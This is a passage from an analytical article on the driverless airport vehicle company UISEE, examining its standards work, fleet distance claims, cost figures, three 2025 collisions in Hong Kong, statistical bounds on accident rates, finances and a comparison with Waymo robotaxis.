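The planned Chinese airport standard could fill more of the gap by giving buyers a common set of 70 test scenarios, including the airport-specific ones. According to Gasgoo, it would also cover how airports accept and operate the vehicles, which companies and airports have often negotiated case by case. Someone involved in the research told Gasgoo that it would probably start as a group standard, which an industry association issues and companies adopt voluntarily, and later become an industry or national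 standard. Gasgoo gives no pass marks, which matter because completing a scenario once is a much weaker test than completing it a thousand times in bad weather.

The Civil Aviation Administration of China, the national regulator, also has a roadmap for unmanned airport equipment. Gabriella describes the Hangzhou trial as one of the first deployments to follow it, but does not list the roadmap's requirements. The roadmap is therefore a sign of official support, but not evidence that the tractors passed a particular test.

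UISEE tells investors that its leading position lets it contribute to industry standards and policy. Wu also sits on an expert committee for testing driverless vehicles on Beijing's roads. Regulators need people with this kind of experience, but a company that dominates the regional airport market would benefit from a standard written around its own products. Airports, ground workers and rival manufacturers should have a say in the tests too.

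### What UISEE can learn from Level 2 cars

Nearly all of UISEE's revenue comes from Level 4, but it also sells Level 2 and L2+ systems to carmakers. That business grew suddenly in 2025, when a new customer ordered 30,000 kits at a relatively low price. UISEE delivered 7,829 kits of all types that year, up from 168 in 2024, but its revenue from kits fell from RMB 48.7 million to RMB 10.5 million. About RMB 8.9 million of the 2025 kit revenue came from Level 2 and L2+ kits. If these were nearly all of the kits delivered, they sold for roughly RMB 1,100 each. The average price in 2024, when almost all the kits were Level 4, was RMB 290,000.

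Test data from these cars would be useful to UISEE because they meet far more pedestrians, vehicles and odd road layouts than a few dozen tractors do. The data may also reveal a mistake by the system each time a driver brakes or takes the wheel. UISEE expects one of its low-cost controllers to include a "shadow mode", in which software typically makes decisions without acting on them, so engineers can compare those decisions with what the driver did.

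Such comparisons have limits. When a driver brakes, nobody learns whether the system would have braked a moment later. If drivers switch the system off in heavy snow, the data will contain few of the conditions that matter most at Urumqi. The equipment also differs, with UISEE's controllers ranging from 10 trillion operations per second for Level 2+ to 1,000 trillion for Level 4. A car on a city street also won't encounter a taxiing aircraft or pull a train of baggage carts.

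UISEE may not get all the data either. Under its typical development agreements with vehicle manufacturers, the two sides share the data from development, but the manufacturer alone owns the data once mass production begins. If the 30,000-kit order has similar terms, UISEE would need the carmaker's permission to learn from most of those cars.

Even with full access, Level 2 driving can't test a Level 4 fallback, because the driver takes over at the point where the fallback would begin. Engineers have to test the fallback on the Level 4 system itself, for example by covering a sensor or cutting the network connection. UISEE plans large-scale tests that connect real hardware to a simulator, as part of the remote-support system due in March 2027. These would let it try such failures without putting an aircraft at risk.

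## Results so far, compared with robotaxis

UISEE missed the timetable that Wu gave Liu in 2017. Wu had said mass production might begin in 2018, but that year the company was only starting its Hong Kong tests, and it didn't get approval to run without a safety driver until the end of 2019. UISEE counts 117 vehicles in its vehicle business in 2023, 204 in 2024 and 216 in 2025, which are tiny numbers by a carmaker's standards. Many companies in this field have missed their dates, and Wu did say "might", but the main attraction of bounded sites in 2017 was that they would be quick to deploy.

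### Hong Kong, Urumqi and Changi

UISEE's longest operating record is in Hong Kong. Gasgoo's *UISEE Lists on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* cites figures from early April 2026 for a fleet there of over 70 vehicles, including at least 56 tractors, eight patrol cars and six shuttle buses. The fleet had driven more than 4 million km in over 1,500 days of routine operation, and it serves more than 300 flights a day.

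Counted back from April 2026, 1,500 days began in early 2022, about two years after the approval. Daily driverless work may have started later than the approval suggests, or the pandemic may have interrupted it. The distance is also uncertain, since a month later UISEE gave a lower figure of just over 3.6 million km. One total may include driving with a safety driver aboard. Either figure works out to less than 40 km a day for each vehicle in today's fleet. Airport tractors make short trips and then wait for the next flight.

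Urumqi airport's first driverless vehicles arrived in 2021, and its tractors began commercial work on the main apron areas in late 2024, according to Gasgoo. By August 2026 the airport had more than 70 driverless vehicles, which had driven a total of 1.6 million km. Its 52 driverless tractors carry over 90% of cargo and mail transfers. This is the best evidence for Wu's case so far, because an airport with severe winters now depends on driverless vehicles for an essential job.

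The Urumqi distance is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. In May, UISEE put its total for all airports at 4.6 million km, which leaves about 1 million km outside Hong Kong. To reach 1.6 million km by mid-August, Urumqi's vehicles would have had to average at least 85 km a day each, more than twice the Hong Kong average. It seems more likely that the two distances were counted differently.

UISEE's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that formal driverless operation has begun at Singapore's Changi airport. It also reports that over 100 driverless vehicles are working for one unnamed airport customer in mainland China. Changi has leased only 20 vehicles, until the end of 2027.

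### Why 0.8 yuan against 2.2 doesn't measure autonomy

Urumqi's airport authority puts running costs at about 2.2 yuan per km for a diesel tractor and 0.8 yuan for a driverless electric one, a drop of 64%. Gasgoo warns against crediting the whole saving to autonomy. The airport switched from diesel to electric and removed the driver at the same time, and an electric tractor with a driver would also be cheaper to run than a diesel one. A fair test would compare electric tractors with and without drivers, and include the cost of sensors, software, maintenance and remote staff.

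The figures are so low that they probably leave out wages. If a tractor covers 30,000 km a year, a generous estimate at about 80 km a day, and has one driver who costs RMB 60,000 a year, the driver alone would cost 2 yuan per km. That leaves 0.2 of the 2.2 yuan for diesel. Round-the-clock work takes three or four drivers, who would cost 6 to 8 yuan per km. However, at an assumed 7 yuan a litre, 2.2 yuan buys 0.31 litres of diesel, and a heavy tractor could believably burn that much in a kilometre. The comparison may therefore cover little more than the cost of diesel against the cost of electricity.

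The price of the vehicle also seems to be missing. UISEE's average price of roughly RMB 900,000 per vehicle, spread over five years at 30,000 km a year, comes to 6 yuan per km. Saving 1.4 yuan per km over Urumqi's 1.6 million km would have come to RMB 2.2 million, while 52 tractors at that average price would cost about RMB 47 million. Driverless tractors may well pay for themselves at Urumqi, but the savings would have to come from wages.

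### Three collisions

In its prospectus, UISEE reports no "material" safety issue or car accident since the start of 2023, but it also describes three collisions at Hong Kong's airport in 2025, in which nobody was hurt. It doesn't claim that its 9.2 million driverless kilometres were free of accidents.

On 22 June two driverless staff buses carrying no passengers collided at an intersection. On 19 August a remote operator sent a stopped bus into an aircraft towing vehicle. On 30 September a UISEE employee driving a bus manually during an inspection hit two parked vehicles and a charging unit. UISEE dismissed the driver. The last collision doesn't count against the driving system, but it shows that driverless fleets still sometimes need people to move the vehicles.

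The June collision is the hardest to reconcile with Wu's argument. In 2017 Wu said that engineers could test all possible conditions in a fixed environment. The two buses that collided ran on fixed routes to a known timetable, and UISEE had supplied both. They had no equipment for communicating with each other because they weren't scheduled to meet at that intersection. UISEE says the accuracy of its algorithms was not at fault. Yet its remedies included new logic for deciding which bus goes first, lower speeds near intersections and more time to brake, all of which change how the system drives.

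The aftermath fits Wu's argument better. The collision was minor, and the two routes did not return to normal operation until 28 July, after the changes. UISEE agreed to pay about HK$168,000 for the human drivers who filled in while the driverless buses were suspended.

All three collisions involved buses, although only six of UISEE's 70-odd vehicles in Hong Kong are shuttle buses. Outsiders can't tell how much worse the buses' record is without separate figures for the distances driven by buses and tractors. Companies also write prospectuses for investors, so they might leave out a scrape at a factory.

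### What the distance can prove

The formula used earlier for UISEE's delivery tests also gives an upper limit on accident rates. The chance of an accident-free run falls to 5% when the run is about three times the average distance between accidents. After *n* km without a given kind of accident, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/*n* per km.

If there were no injuries in UISEE's 9.2 million km, the upper bound would be 0.33 injury accidents per million km, or one every 3 million km. UISEE reports no injuries in the three Hong Kong collisions but doesn't say whether there were any over the whole 9.2 million km. Its vehicles in Hong Kong had at least two collisions of any severity during about 3.6 million km of driverless operation. The corresponding upper bound for two events is 6.3 divided by the distance, or 1.75 collisions per million km.

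Neither number is much use for comparing death rates. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or 0.0075 per million km. At that rate, human drivers would have a 93% chance of covering 9.2 million km without a death. A driverless fleet would need to cover about 400 million km without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A slow airport tractor should be compared with human drivers on the same apron rather than on public roads.

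### Whether success spreads

UISEE's 90.5% share of the airport market in Greater China was worth RMB 89.5 million in 2025. That market grew by only 5% that year, and Wu told Gasgoo that driverless vehicles still make up a low single-digit percentage of airport vehicles. The percentages in UISEE's prospectus imply that its airport revenue from selling and leasing vehicles fell from about RMB 88 million in 2024 to RMB 76 million in 2025. Growth in other places more than made up for the fall.

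UISEE ranks sixth across all closed scenarios, with 3.1% of the market. The five companies ahead of it all work in mining, and the largest has 24.7%. Bounded sites have produced a business worth RMB 5.8 billion a year, which is good evidence for Wu's general argument. The evidence that success at airports carries over to other sites is weaker, because specialists entered mining first.

Wu expects driverless city deliveries to follow airports and factories by a few years, but one Beijing company has already delivered over 10,000 Level 4 vehicles, mainly for urban logistics, according to the prospectus. By comparison, UISEE had deployed just over 1,400 vehicles and kits by May 2026. Small delivery vans carry no passengers, so they keep some of the safety advantages of a bounded site even when they drive outside one.

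Wu's worry about stationing engineers at every site has eased a little. UISEE says that since the second half of 2025, deployment has taken one to two weeks instead of a month when the customer or site resembles an earlier one. Even at two weeks each, one engineer would need 385 years to cover Wu's 10,000 sites. The next test may be in Xinjiang, where the airport group plans to extend the service from Urumqi to all 27 of its airports. The model isn't scaling if the twentieth airport needs as many engineers as the second.

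The Munich project with Lufthansa can't count as a result yet, because Gasgoo gives no number of vehicles or start date. Wu said UISEE would explore automating apron work within an international airline's operations. In August, UISEE was still seeking the CE marking it needs for Europe.

### The AI driver sums

Wu's figure of a million AI drivers is closer to an ambition than a forecast. Reaching it from 1,400 vehicles and kits would take growth of 93% a year for ten years, or 272% a year for five. The number of vehicles in UISEE's main business grew by 6% in 2025. Kits fitted to other companies' vehicles could grow much faster, and UISEE says it delivered several hundred Level 4 units to individual customers in the first half of 2026.

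If UISEE collected Wu's $10,000 a year for each of the 1,400 vehicles, it would receive $14 million, or about RMB 100 million. That is less than half of its 2025 loss of RMB 230.2 million. Of UISEE's 110 customers in 2025, 73 were new, so at most 37 of the previous year's 100 bought again. Vehicles last for years and few airports need more every year, but a subscription business can't work with so few returning customers.

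| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 98.6 million | RMB 162.7 million |
| Gross margin | 56.4% | 52.9% |
| Loss | RMB 110.0 million | RMB 126.4 million |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 111% | 78% |

In the six months covered by its latest results, UISEE's revenue rose by 65%, but its loss also grew, partly because of listing costs and higher research spending. Kits and software brought in nearly three-quarters of the extra revenue, so complete vehicles of the kind airports buy contributed less to the growth. Some city customers paid late. The listing left UISEE with RMB 801 million in cash, enough for almost four years at the rate its operations used cash in those six months. UISEE expects to break even within three years of the prospectus.

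### What Wu has said about robotaxis

Wu has never made a detailed public case against robotaxis. Wu came closest in 2017, telling Liu that "either you don't rush to commercialize, like Google", or you sell early under the limits Wu had described. Google's driverless project had become Waymo by then. Wu presented the two as alternatives and didn't call Google's choice unsafe. The phrase "Robotaxi frenzy" is Gasgoo's, though it could be mistaken for Wu's.

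In the same interview, Wu compared start-ups to cheap, fast steamboats whose owners are "not afraid of capsizing", and big companies to cruise ships. Wu was talking about business, where a small company can survive choosing the wrong product. The comparison is somewhat at odds with Wu's later claim that 99 out of 100 is worth nothing, because a mistake next to an aircraft is expensive for a company of any size.

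UISEE also plans to move into robotaxis. It has budgeted RMB 191.8 million for a robotaxi version of U-Drive and had spent RMB 9.8 million of that by the end of 2025. A Nasdaq-listed robotaxi company, which the prospectus does not name, is in turn testing vehicles at airports, where UISEE already operates.

### The case for open roads now

Waymo has driven about 200 million miles (320 million km) with nobody at the wheel, 35 times UISEE's total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, which has as much to gain from good results as Wu does. But American operators must report such crashes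 to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check the count, and UISEE has published nothing comparable.

Tony Han, who runs the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, argues for large-scale deployment now. Han also has a commercial interest, but Wu's own premises strongly support Han's argument. In 2017 Wu cited a McKinsey estimate that removing human error could cut road deaths by 90%. If anything close to that is true, each year of delay on open roads leads to deaths that driverless cars could have prevented, and driverless baggage tractors prevent very few of them. Waymo's results also weaken Wu's 2017 claim that AI was too limited for places where anything can happen.

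The halt of Baidu's robotaxis in 2026 is a reason to expand in steps and to plan for mass failures. A stopped fleet in a city can block traffic and strand passengers, and the operator can't clear the streets the way an airport can clear an apron. But a stoppage is different from a crash, and Urumqi's tractors could also all stop at once, so the halt doesn't show that expansion has to begin at airports.

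### Why the kilometres don't compare

Comparing by distance favors faster vehicles because they travel farther in the same time. The table assumes average speeds of 10 km/h for UISEE and 30 km/h for Waymo, since the two companies' actual averages may differ.

| | UISEE | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 9.2 million km | 320 million km |
| Hours at the assumed speed | 0.9 million | 10.7 million |
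| Upper bound for a kind of accident that never happened | 0.33 per million km | 0.009 per million km |

Waymo's lead shrinks from 35 times to about 12 when measured in hours, which may be a better guide to how many people and vehicles each fleet has encountered. Hours aren't a fair measure either, because a robotaxi encounters children, cyclists and drunk drivers, while an airport tractor works among staff trained in the rules. The tractor has its own hazards, such as towing a train of heavy carts and passing under aircraft wings.

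The harm from a collision also differs. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h can kill someone, while a tractor at walking pace may injure nobody but still ground an aircraft full of passengers. Adding the two fleets' kilometres together, or dividing one by the other, hides these differences. A more useful comparison would set each fleet against human drivers doing the same job in the same place. Waymo has published such a comparison. For UISEE, it would require collision records for Hong Kong's human tractor and bus drivers, per hour worked, from before and after the driverless vehicles arrived.
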